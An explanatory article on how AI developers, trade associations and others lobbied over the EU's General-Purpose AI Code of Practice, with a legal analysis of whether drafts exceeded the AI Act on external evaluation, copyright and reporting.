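# Lobbying by AI developers and the US government over the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

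## The AI Act and the code of practice it called for

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. A company that signs the Code and follows it can cite this as evidence that it complies with the AI Act, the European Union's binding law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code between autumn 2024 and July 2025. During that time, Meta, Google, Microsoft, trade groups and the US government complained that the drafts went beyond what the law requires, and pressed for a narrower Code.

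### What the Act requires of model providers

Most of the AI Act covers AI systems, meaning finished products and their uses, but one chapter covers the models underneath them, regardless of how those models are used. Its duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. These duties apply wherever the company is based, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from March 2025, so American laboratories that offer their models in the EU have the same duties as French ones.

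Every provider has four main duties under Article 53, and the European Commission's *Article 53* gives their current official wording:

- Keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it over on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models.
- Give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do.
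- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, the provider must identify and respect any rights reservation, a copyright holder's machine-readable refusal to allow text and data mining of a work.
- Publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

The AI Office prepared that template separately from the Code. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties, but they must still have a copyright policy and provide the summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

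Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, such as by making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). In early 2025, the Commission estimated that such a training run cost tens of millions of euros and said that only a handful of companies were developing models of this kind. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the provider of a model above it can argue that its model does not.

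Article 55 adds four duties for the provider of such a model (full text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*). The provider must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those that arise during development. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

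The article leaves others to decide how often a provider must test, who should do the testing, how much risk is too much, and what "adequate" protection means for model weights that a foreign intelligence service might want to steal.

### Why the details went into a code

EU lawmakers settled the outline of the Act in negotiations that ended in December 2023. Article 56, which provides for codes of practice, gives no explicit reason for leaving the detail to a code, but the reasoning is fairly easy to infer from the structure of the law. The EU usually regulates products by writing general requirements into law and leaving the technical specifications to standardisation bodies. For general-purpose models those standards did not exist, and the duties would apply from 2 August 2025 regardless. In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs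 of the drafting process described their text as a "bridge" to future standards. A code is also easier to revise than a regulation. The AI Office plans to review this one at least every two years, and it would be hard to revise a regulation that often through a full EU legislative procedure.

A more basic difficulty is that the arrangement moved some policy choices from the legislature to a drafting exercise in which the regulated companies took part. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) illustrate this with copyright in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament. The Act sets a high-level duty that companies can meet by quite different technical means. Rightsholders wanted strict measures, while providers wanted room to choose. In Marcelin and Apraxine's reading, the law was uncertain enough that the Code could have accommodated either.

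artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56* sets out what the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, must aim for in the code. The code should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It should identify the types of systemic risk and set procedures for assessing and managing them in proportion to their severity and probability. It should also contain commitments or measures with clear objectives, and take account of all interested parties, "including affected persons". The AI Office may invite all providers to take part in the drafting, while civil society, academia and other industry "may support the process".

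In its March 2025 answers, the European Commission also said the chairs could not redefine the Act's key terms, change the threshold for systemic risk, or settle questions of enforcement, fines or liability. The Code could, however, include commitments to report additional information and to involve third parties, as long as providers needed these to comply effectively with the Act. The main legal argument over the drafts became how much latitude this gave the chairs.

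### What signing brings, and what refusing costs

Providers may "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard appears, but only such a standard brings a presumption of conformity, meaning that the law presumes a company that follows the standard is compliant. The code's first draft included a warning that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect".

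The practical benefits are larger. In its guidance on signing, the European Commission (2025) committed to focusing its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, so they know what they need to get right. It also promised to treat signatories that had not implemented every measure immediately after signing as acting in good faith. The European Commission's questions and answers on the final Code apply this leniency to the first year from 2 August 2025.

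A provider that does not sign must still meet all its duties under the Act. It has to show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means", report the measures it has taken, and explain why they suffice. The Commission suggests doing this with a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the Code. The company can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, since the AI Office will know less about how the company works. The Code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that reject it, so all providers have reason to care about its wording.

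The maximum fine is the same for signatories and non-signatories. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets it at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, and a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. The Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act, giving false information or none, failing to carry out measures the Commission has requested, or refusing it access to a model for evaluation. Breaking a commitment in the Code is not in itself grounds for a fine, but the Commission has to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount, and its March 2025 answers indicate that it may do so in the provider's favour. Its power to fine began on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

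A provider can opt out of a chapter and lose only the benefits for that chapter. It can also withdraw its signature at any time.

### How the drafting worked

The AI Office appointed five chairs and eight vice-chairs (together, "the chairs") and divided them among four working groups. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert led the group on transparency and copyright, which concerned every provider. The other three groups dealt only with systemic risk. Mattias Samwald's group covered how to identify and assess risks, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's group covered technical mitigation, and the group led by Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, covered governance inside companies.

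About 1,000 stakeholders took part in the working groups and workshops, among them companies, academics, civil society organisations, rightsholders and national officials. The Commission's final count, which covers the whole process from July 2024, is more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. An opening consultation had drawn nearly 430 submissions by the time of the first draft.

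Each round followed roughly the same course. The chairs issued a draft, participants commented in writing on an online platform, and the working groups met so that the chairs could hear objections and ask questions. The chairs also met officials from the member states. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) records 354 written submissions on the first draft. After the deadline for those comments, the chairs had only three weeks to read them and produce the second draft.

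Providers had their own workshops from the beginning. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) mentions one held before any draft existed. More followed, with minutes for all participants. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) mentions plans for extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on others' models. This unequal access to the chairs matters when estimating what lobbying achieved.

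| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | The AI Office holds the opening plenary |
| October 2024 | The chairs begin their work |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft; written comments due by 28 November |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft; comments due by 15 January 2025 |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, about three weeks later than planned; comments due by 30 March |
| 2 May 2025 | The Act's deadline for a finished code passes without one |
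| 10 July 2025 | Final Code |
| 1 August 2025 | The AI Office and the AI Board publish their assessment of the Code |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties in Articles 53 and 55 begin to apply |

The Commission and the member states, through the AI Board, had to assess whether the chairs' Code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and both confirmed that it was adequate. The Act originally also let the Commission give the Code "general validity" across the EU by an implementing act, a binding decision that a committee of national experts could block. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), removed that option, and the Commission's assessment of adequacy is now enough. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that the lists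 of duties in Articles 53 and 55 did not change.

### Why a voluntary code invites bargaining

The code is of little use to the regulator if nobody signs it, because the AI Office would then have to examine each company's own compliance scheme separately, without a common format and with less information to start from. With so few companies developing frontier models, each refusal matters. In August 2025, when Meta had already refused to sign, Marcelin and Apraxine wrote that getting all major providers to sign would be an important step in implementing the Act.

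Signing the Code makes sense for a provider if its measures are less burdensome than building a separate case for compliance and facing closer questioning. Each demanding measure the chairs add makes signing less attractive, and at some point a provider will prefer to demonstrate compliance separately, which the Act expressly allows. A provider therefore doesn't need to persuade the chairs that a measure is unlawful or even unwise. It may be enough for them to believe that the provider won't sign if the measure is included. Because providers can opt out by chapter, they can limit this threat to one chapter, such as copyright.

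The Commission had some leverage. If no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could impose common rules by implementing act, and those would bind all providers. Companies that wrecked the process might therefore have ended up with rules they could not decline. But the test of adequacy is whether the code covers the duties in the Act, and Article 56 does not provide for common rules if an adequate code exists and the main providers refuse to sign it.

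The adequacy test also limited what the chairs could concede, since a text that did not adequately cover Articles 53 and 55 would have failed it. They could not ask for whatever they thought prudent either, because the European Commission describes the Code as a tool that neither creates new obligations nor extends existing ones. Article 55 specifies so little that the chairs still had considerable latitude within these limits. The companies could keep bargaining after July 2025, since the AI Office has to invite signatories to sign again when it updates the Code.

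## What the companies and trade groups asked for, November 2024 to April 2025

The technology industry wanted the Code before it had seen a draft. In October 2024, a month before the first draft, CCIA Europe, a Brussels trade group for large technology companies, held a round table on the drafting. In *European AI Roundtable Tackles Challenges in Drafting GPAI Code of Practice* (2024), the group wrote that developers needed the Code for the clarity and guidance that the political deal on the Act "never provided". Over the next six months, companies and associations complained that they were getting extra obligations instead. They mostly agreed on that complaint but agreed less on what to do about it.

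Much of the lobbying took place in private, but some of it is visible in Germany's register of lobbyists, the Lobbyregister, which publishes position papers that companies send to federal ministries and members of the Bundestag, with dates and recipients. Microsoft Deutschland GmbH filed its papers under an entry on the AI Act as a whole, the Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025). Google Germany GmbH has an entry on the Code alone, the Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025).

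Like the other member states, Germany had a voice in the process, although its government did not write the Code. A company could therefore also reach the AI Office through a sympathetic German ministry.

### From the first draft to the January deadline

Less is on record about the first draft, of November 2024, than about the two that followed. Google sent the German economics ministry an 11-page paper on 23 October, before the first draft came out. Microsoft sent the same ministry four pages on 13 December, about two weeks after comments on that draft closed. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), an investigation by two groups that campaign against corporate influence, technology companies objected to provisions in both of the first two drafts on checking the copyright status of datasets obtained from others and ensuring lawful access to protected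 works.

On 15 January, the deadline for comments on the second draft, Google sent the economics ministry a 102-page document, which may well have been a copy of Google's full comments.

Two days later, eight industry associations sent the Commission a joint statement on how it was implementing the Act. As Agence Europe reported in *Digital lobbies believe AI Act's "overly complex" implementation risks penalising EU* (2025), they wrote that the Code would add requirements of a "political or legislative nature" that the Act did not foresee. They also criticised the short deadlines and a separate proposal on liability for harm caused by AI. Nevertheless, the *Joint Industry Statement on the Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) from Orgalim, a federation of European manufacturers and one of the signatories, describes the Code as an important opportunity to provide legal certainty.

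The European Writers' Council, which wanted stricter copyright rules, also complained about the deadlines. It protested privately about a "rushed procedure" to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology.

Google also complained at a private meeting with the Commission in January that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers in the process. Developers were outnumbered, since the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations to take part. But Google had better access than most participants to the chairs, who were writing the text. The chairs held separate workshops for providers, which some 350 of the other organisations could not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 15 US companies, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, made up nearly half of a reported list of those invited to the workshops. Its sources also said that other participants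 never received the minutes they had been promised.

### Meta and Google go public in February

On 4 February 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's most senior lobbyist, spoke at an event the company held in Brussels. Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"* (2025) quotes Kaplan calling the Code "unworkable and infeasible" and a source of "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models". Meta had a direct interest in that point because it let others download its Llama models. According to Turner, in *EU's AI Rules Facing Big Tech Backlash Ahead of Paris Summit*, Kaplan said Meta would not sign the Code in its current form and that the text went beyond the scope of the AI Act. Neither report mentions a specific measure Meta wanted changed.

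Meta made much the same argument in a confidential paper on the second draft, calling the text "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained the paper and quotes only these general criticisms.

Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, called the Code a "step in the wrong direction" in an interview with Politico the same month. The phrase also appears in GZERO Media's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe* (2025). Walker was more specific than Kaplan, and objected to the provisions on copyright and third-party testing. He was less definite about signing. Turner reported that Google's decision could depend on discussions at the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments and companies in Paris a few days later.

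At the summit, Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". The companies could cite this promise against any measure they thought went too far.

### The papers on the second draft

Microsoft made no comparable public attack. On 10 February it sent a ten-page paper and a two-page paper to the German economics ministry. The shorter one, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (2025), credits the draft with "some welcome improvements and clarifications" before asking for substantial revisions. Microsoft wanted the Code to stay closer to the scope of the Act and to define outcomes instead of prescribing methods.

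Microsoft objected to several duties that would apply to every provider. It wrote that documenting each stage of training could reveal trade secrets, and that listing the tasks a model may perform could confuse the companies building products on it. It also asked the chairs to delete two copyright measures because they would make providers prove their compliance proactively, which in its view reversed the burden of proof. It was willing to keep measures that helped providers set up suitable policies and procedures.

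The rest of the paper covers models with systemic risk. Under the second draft, providers would have committed a specific percentage of engineering hours to assessing risk. Microsoft thought this would discourage them from automating the work. It wanted to replace six-monthly reports with updates after major shifts in a model's risk profile. It also argued that security requirements should vary with the risk to each asset and rely on existing technical standards where possible.

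Microsoft also opposed giving external evaluators engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access to models. It proposed that, once a model was on the market, the Code recognise other kinds of outside scrutiny, such as independent research and bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws).

A week later, on 17 February, Google sent two papers to the German finance ministry and a single page to members of the Bundestag. On 25 February it sent another paper to the digital ministry. The shorter of the two finance ministry papers, Google Germany's *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* (2025), is harsher than Microsoft's and does not praise the draft. Google warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules", including ideas that lawmakers had debated and rejected while negotiating the Act. It also told the ministry that "members of civil society" led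 the working groups. This was a strange description of the leaders, who were independent experts and included prominent computer scientists and lawyers.

Some of Google's requests were fairly moderate. It asked the chairs to require only "reasonable efforts" to respect opt-outs and check acquired datasets, not to delete these duties. It also asked them to exclude any effect of the copyright rules outside the EU, and suggested that providers report a model's size in bands instead of its exact parameter count (the number of adjustable values in the model).

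Google opposed mandatory third-party risk assessments because they could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks. In the next sentence of its paper, Google recommended "independent testing" instead, without explaining how the two differ.

### Reactions to the third draft

The third draft got a better reception. On 8 April, nine days after comments closed, Microsoft sent the economics ministry a five-page paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Microsoft welcomed several improvements and singled out the transparency section as better aligned with the Act. It still considered other provisions too complex, too inflexible or beyond the law, and this time it proposed an amendment to almost every measure it criticised.

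Some of these amendments are narrow. Microsoft wanted to give ranges instead of exact numbers for training data, and to test a model only in languages the provider claims to support, not in all major European languages. It objected to formal qualifications such as a PhD for members of a provider's own evaluation teams, partly because security engineers often run tests that researchers designed.

Other requests would have removed whole duties. Microsoft wanted to drop reports on "near-misses", events that could have become serious incidents but did not, and to make any reporting beyond confirmed serious incidents voluntary. It also wanted to drop an assessment due four weeks after a provider notified the Commission of a model with systemic risk. Microsoft argued that the provider would usually still be training the model at that point, so the assessment would be incomplete and misleading.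 This is one of the more persuasive objections in the paper, because the practical problem exists whatever one thinks of the Act's scope.

Microsoft asked the chairs to encourage external evaluation instead of requiring it. Before a model's release, even this encouragement would apply only if the model posed additional risks compared with existing ones, the provider lacked sufficient expertise of its own, and it could find qualified assessors. A large developer with a good internal team would rarely meet all three conditions. Microsoft relied partly on Recital 114, an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble that mentions internal or external testing. Two months earlier, it had criticised the chairs for treating recitals as enforceable obligations. These positions are compatible, because a recital may help interpret a duty without creating one, but each side evidently used the preamble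 where it helped its case.

Microsoft's summary reduced copyright to one point, with no detailed amendment. The point was about which machine-readable opt-outs a provider's web crawlers must follow, but the wording does not make clear whether Microsoft wanted to add to the recognised methods or limit them.

### The trade groups

In a document for the Swedish ministry responsible for AI policy, BusinessEurope, the confederation of European employers' organisations, called copyright the "make or break" chapter of the Code because it affected how companies collect training data. A representative of an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to" the resistance on copyright. Microsoft's April paper gives the opposite impression, but the third draft had already softened the copyright measures by then.

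German associations commented as the consultation on the third draft ended. On 28 March, the internet industry association eco published *Positionpaper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which calls for practical and legally sound rules. Three days later, the industry federation BDI published *Risks to Europe's Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which praises the Commission's intention but warns that costly reporting and compliance duties could hold back investment, especially in industrial uses of AI.

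The best-known appeal of the spring was an open letter from national digital associations, *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025), which called the third draft an "encouraging - but still insufficient" step in the right direction. The letter proposes no amendments to particular measures. Allied for Startups, one of the signatories, summarized it in the *Industry Joint Statement on the Code of Practice on General-Purpose AI* as a request for lighter burdens, simpler obligations and legal clarity for companies that modify or deploy models. The request for legal clarity reflects a distinct European interest, because many more European companies adapt someone else's model than train a frontier model themselves. Those companies feared that adapting a model would subject them to a provider's duties.

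Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* (2025) reported 12 signatory associations, while the letter and the Allied for Startups page each list 15. Only the letter lists the French association Numeum, and only the Allied for Startups page lists an association of Danish entrepreneurs.

Eight industry groups from Central and Eastern Europe were far more specific in a separate letter of 1 April 2025. Three of them, from Poland, Slovakia and the Czech Republic, had also signed the open letter. They agreed that the third draft improved on the second, then set out objections under 11 headings. Several concern copyright:

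- **Opt-outs:** Websites commonly use robots.txt, a text file that tells web crawlers which pages to avoid. The groups wanted the Code to consider other protocols only if model developers had agreed to them. General acceptance would not be enough, so developers could have blocked an opt-out method that everyone else used.
- **Memorisation:** Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. The groups wanted to delete a duty to make reasonable efforts against this, arguing that the risk arises in finished products and not in the model.
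- **Search results:** The draft asked companies that run search engines to ensure that a website's ranking would not suffer if it opted out of AI training. The groups wanted to delete this too, although it affects few companies besides Google and Microsoft.
- **Acquired datasets:** A provider that asked a supplier how it had collected its data, and got no answer, should still be free to use the data.

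In the same letter, the groups asked the chairs to remove external assessment from the Code entirely and called loss of control over AI a theoretical risk without adequate scientific evidence. They also wrote that the draft, "[l]ike the AI Act", was not rooted in scientific practice, so they were partly objecting to the Act itself, even though they asked for a Code "strictly aligned" with it.

These associations were not independent of the companies. The Lobbyregister's *Microsoft Deutschland GmbH* (2025) lists 50 memberships, including Bitkom, which signed the open letter, and eco. Microsoft declares in the same entry that it helps write its associations' position papers. This does not prove that Microsoft wrote any part of these texts, and the associations have many other members. But treating each letter as a separate interest would overstate how many were objecting.

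### Where the demands agreed and differed

The table compares the papers that contain specific requests. Microsoft's column combines its February and April papers, so some requests refer to measures that the third draft had already changed. Google's column covers only the second draft.

| Subject | Microsoft | Google | Central and Eastern European groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation | Encourage it in limited cases, with flexible methods | No mandatory third-party assessments | Delete the provisions |
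| Copyright | Delete two measures (February); revise the rules on opt-outs (April) | "Reasonable efforts" on opt-outs and datasets; no effect outside the EU | Accept only opt-out protocols that developers agree to; delete the measures on memorisation and search |
| Documentation | Ranges for data; nothing on computing used to run the model | Size in bands; less detail on computing, energy and data | Less detail in the public summary of training data |
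| Systemic risks | Make harmful manipulation optional | Only risks that providers can mitigate in the model | Questioned harmful manipulation and loss of control |
| Reporting | No routine six-monthly reports; near-misses voluntary | Fewer reports; no prescribed methods for meeting targets | Delete unspecified requests for "additional information" |
| Models inside products | Leave these to the Act's rules on AI systems | Keep to risks at the model level | Delete the duty to assess models by their later use |

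All three wanted to end mandatory external evaluation, and all three distinguished between the model and the products built on it. If the Code covered only what a provider can measure in the model itself, responsibility for harms that depend on how people use the model would move to downstream companies. Microsoft argued that manipulation, for example, depends heavily on how a company deploys a model, and that the Act already bans manipulative techniques in AI systems.

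They differed more in how much of the text they would have kept. Microsoft often offered replacement wording, while the Central and Eastern European groups more often asked for deletion. Google's middle position on copyright was a duty of reasonable efforts, which would still bind providers but be much easier for them to accept than a guarantee. Meta is hard to compare with the others because its known statements from these months are mostly about the Code as a whole. The one specific issue it is known to have raised, the burden on open-source models, also concerned the Central and Eastern European groups.

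### Amendments, competitiveness and the threat not to sign

The detailed amendments were mostly meant for officials at a ministry or the AI Office, who could put them into the next draft. Some would have been useful even to a regulator determined to keep the Code strict. Microsoft relied on detailed amendments the most. It doesn't threaten to refuse to sign in either of its two papers, and the April paper describes the Code as potentially an "agile and practical method" of showing compliance.

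Arguments about competitiveness had a wider audience. Google told the German finance ministry that complex rules would hurt the EU at a time of low productivity growth and declining investment. It said the industries that would suffer included car making, chemicals and banking, which are important to Germany. The open letter cited Mario Draghi's 2024 report on Europe's economic weakness, and the Central and Eastern European groups cited the Competitiveness Compass, the Commission's plan for cutting red tape. Kaplan went beyond the Code and called EU fines on American technology companies "tariffs".

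Neither Google's two-page paper nor the two association letters estimate what complying with the Code would cost, so the claim that the Code would slow European growth is unsupported. The argument was still shrewd, because the Commission had made simplification a priority.

Only the companies could threaten not to sign. Meta did so openly, and Google did so implicitly by leaving the question open. The Central and Eastern European associations made the milder point that providers would be more likely to adopt a Code that was simpler than the alternatives. Kaplan's refusal applied to the draft as it then stood, so Meta could still change its mind if the chairs revised it. But without a public list of the changes Meta needed, outsiders could not tell whether any version that satisfied the Act would have been acceptable to Meta. The third draft was milder in several respects, but Meta still refused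 to sign the final Code.

CCIA Europe was still dissatisfied in July. In *AI Act* (2025), its statement on the final Code, it complained of a "disproportionate burden" on providers.

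## Whether the drafts went beyond the AI Act

Put together, the companies' complaints about overreach make a legal argument in four steps:

1. A code of practice may only specify duties that already exist in Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act.
2. The drafts contained duties that do not appear in those articles.
3. Lawmakers had considered some of these duties while negotiating the Act, and had rejected them.
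4. The chairs therefore exceeded their mandate.

Google's February paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, comes close to making all four points in two pages. The fullest academic version is by the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who argued in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the third draft exceeded the Act on external evaluation and copyright. The law firm Morrison Foerster had already made a similar complaint about the second draft in *AI Compliance or Bureaucratic Burden*, singling out copyright, public transparency about training content, and reporting.

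The third step isn't strictly necessary. If a duty has no basis in the Act, it doesn't matter whether anyone proposed it in 2023. But much of the Act's text is ambiguous, and the history could help to interpret it.

### What a code may contain

The first step is mostly right. Articles 53 and 55 let a provider rely on a code to demonstrate compliance with the obligations in those articles, and a commitment unrelated to those obligations cannot demonstrate compliance with them. The Commission also accepted this principle when it said the Code creates no new obligations.

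Under Article 56, codes should cover "at least" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, which leaves some room for argument about whether they can go further. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a paper on the second draft, argues that EU codes of practice can help companies comply, spread good practice, and record voluntary commitments above the legal minimum. On this view, the companies and their critics were arguing over a false choice. But the paper concedes that this does little to resolve disputes about what the Act itself requires.

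The words "at least" in Article 56 are a weak basis for adding duties, because the issues listed in the same sentence all concern how to carry out a duty in Article 53 or 55. A voluntary extra may still be legitimate, but companies had reason to object if a draft included it among measures meant to show compliance without labelling it as voluntary.

The chairs could also point to the instruction in Article 56 to take "international approaches" into account, which they cited in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Recital 116 repeats the instruction and adds that codes should reflect the state of the art. This supports the chairs' case for practices that companies had already adopted elsewhere. Caroli and Uuk (2025) note in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* that many leading developers already followed the safety commitments made in Seoul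 and had published safety frameworks before the Paris summit. They add that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, had acknowledged that the Code largely matched industry best practice. This makes it hard to argue that the EU invented the idea of a written safety framework. But the instruction only requires that international approaches be considered. It supports the choice of one method over another, but gives the chairs no power to turn an international practice into an EU duty.

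The second step depends on what it means for a duty to "appear" in the Act. If the Act must name each measure, almost the whole Code goes beyond the Act, including the parts the companies welcomed. Article 55, for example, requires "adequate" cybersecurity but names no security controls, so every control in the Code would count as overreach. A code that only repeated the article would not help the companies that had asked for guidance. Marcelin and Apraxine describe the Code's purpose as showing how providers can technically implement high-level obligations, which requires adding detail.

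A measure is outside the Code's scope if it serves no duty in Article 53 or 55 of the Act, and it goes further than specifying a duty if it removes a choice that the Act leaves to the provider. These tests work better than looking for matching words in the Act. Proportionality is a separate objection, because Article 56 requires measures on systemic risk to be proportionate. A company can fairly complain that a report is too frequent or too long even if nobody doubts that reporting serves the Act.

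### What lawmakers had rejected

Google claimed that the second draft revived ideas lawmakers had "debated and rejected". In its short paper, it named only two broad categories: excessive disclosure of proprietary information and unsound safety requirements. The most plausible specific example of a revived idea is external evaluation.

In June 2023, the European Parliament adopted its position for the negotiations with member states. It included a new Article 28b on what lawmakers then called foundation models. Two law firms summarized the article differently. Fieldfisher wrote that developers would have to test their models comprehensively "with the involvement of independent experts", while Sidley wrote in *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) that they "may seek to rely on" such experts. Article 55 of the final Act does not mention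 independent experts.

Lawmakers dropped a requirement for external testing if Fieldfisher is right, or an option that was never mandatory if Sidley is right. Either way, "rejected" is too strong, because the Act's preamble still mentions external testing as a possibility.

It is also hard to tell why lawmakers left a detail out. Neither Parliament nor the member states had proposed codes of practice for these models in their opening positions. The codes emerged from the private final negotiations, after France, Germany and Italy had called for self-regulation through codes of conduct. Lawmakers who removed a detail from an article and created a code in the same deal may have expected the code to settle that detail, or they may equally have wanted to get rid of it. Without a public record of the talks, the third step adds little to the companies' case.

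### External evaluation

Article 55(1)(a) sets a standard for how well providers test their models but does not specify who should do the testing. Recital 114 addresses this more directly, calling for model evaluations, including adversarial testing, "also, as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing".

Microsoft read this as leaving the choice to the provider. Its April paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that the Act requires evaluation but does not mandate a method. Ebers likewise concluded that the Act calls for adversarial testing but not for independent external risk assessments. Ebers cites Recital 114 for this but does not address the recital's mention of external testing. The Decoder had already reported when the first draft appeared that the Act did not yet provide for external audits.

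The best reply is that "as appropriate" does not obviously mean "as the provider prefers". If a company has excellent software engineers but nobody who understands virology, its internal tests for biological weapons risk may be inadequate however many it runs. The AI Office could then reasonably conclude that outside testing was appropriate. Article 55(1)(b) separately requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and they have a commercial interest in a favourable assessment. In its March 2025 answers, the Commission similarly said that the Code could involve third parties where providers needed this to comply effectively.

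This reasoning supports external evaluation in some cases but not all, because the word "internal" in the recital would have no effect if evaluation always had to be external.

A comparison with the rules on AI systems also supports the companies' argument, because lawmakers said so explicitly where they wanted outside assessment to be compulsory. The text of Parliament's 2023 position on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, shows that both the Commission's proposal and Parliament's amendments referred to mandatory third-party assessment of certain AI systems used in regulated products. Parliament also wanted to exclude assessors who had provided the company with other related services in the previous 12 months. Article 55 contains no comparable requirement for models.

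The objection therefore holds against a requirement for external evaluation of every model with systemic risk, regardless of the provider's own expertise, but only partly against a requirement with exceptions. If a provider can avoid external evaluation by showing that its internal testing is good enough for the model in question, the measure could be read as an interpretation of "as appropriate", and the remaining dispute is about how narrow the exceptions are.

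Google also argued that mandatory assessment contradicts the Act's risk-based approach. This argument is weaker, because the measures applied only to models in the Act's highest class, where one would expect a risk-based law to require more.

### Acquired datasets

The companies argued that the copyright duty in Article 53(1)(c) did not extend to investigating datasets they had obtained from others.

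Some check on acquired data follows from the Act, even though Article 53 does not mention third-party datasets. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, explains that training often involves reproducing protected works, which falls under EU law's broad concept of text and data mining. A company that trains on a purchased dataset may therefore be making new copies, for which it needs its own legal basis. If its copyright policy covered only its own web crawlers, it could avoid rights reservations by paying another company to do the scraping.

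Ebers objected to a more specific measure in the third draft, which asked providers to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawler that collected protected content had followed robots.txt. The Act does not expressly impose this obligation, as Ebers says, but the check serves the duty in Article 53(1)(c) because robots.txt is a common way of expressing a rights reservation. Google had also requested the "reasonable efforts" standard in February.

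The objection is partly right here. The Act supports requiring a provider to ask about the history of data that someone else collected, but it gives little support for making the provider guarantee that history, especially if the supplier won't answer.

Ebers has a stronger case on model outputs. The third draft also called for providers to take reasonable steps against the risk that products built on their models would repeatedly generate infringing content. Quintais notes that most of the Act's copyright provisions concern the training stage. A policy for complying with copyright law might reasonably cover a provider's own copying at any stage, but making the provider responsible for its customers' infringements goes further. Ebers finds no basis for this in either the AI Act or the EU's 2019 copyright directive.

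### Training outside the EU

Copyright is territorial, meaning that each jurisdiction's law generally governs copying done there, so training a model in California might not infringe EU copyright. Google therefore asked the chairs to exclude any effect of the copyright measures outside the EU.

Recital 106 in the Act's preamble contradicts this request almost word for word. Under it, any provider that places a model on the EU market should comply with the copyright duty "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the relevant copying took place, so that no provider gains a competitive advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards than the EU's own. The law firm Freshfields describes the aim as preventing a "race to the bottom" in AI training.

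This objection to the Code fails because the chairs were following the AI Act's stated purpose. Google was really objecting to the Act.

The disagreement with the Act is serious, though. Recital 106 can't create a duty by itself, and Article 53 refers only to "Union law on copyright". If that law doesn't apply to copying in California, it is unclear what a policy for complying with it would require there. Quintais points out in Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* that the extension to mining outside the EU comes from the recital. Milejska (2026), in *Copyright law in European Union law and artificial intelligence*, sees a conflict between the EU's ambition to set global AI standards and the territorial nature of copyright, and finds that it creates legal uncertainty for developers outside the EU.

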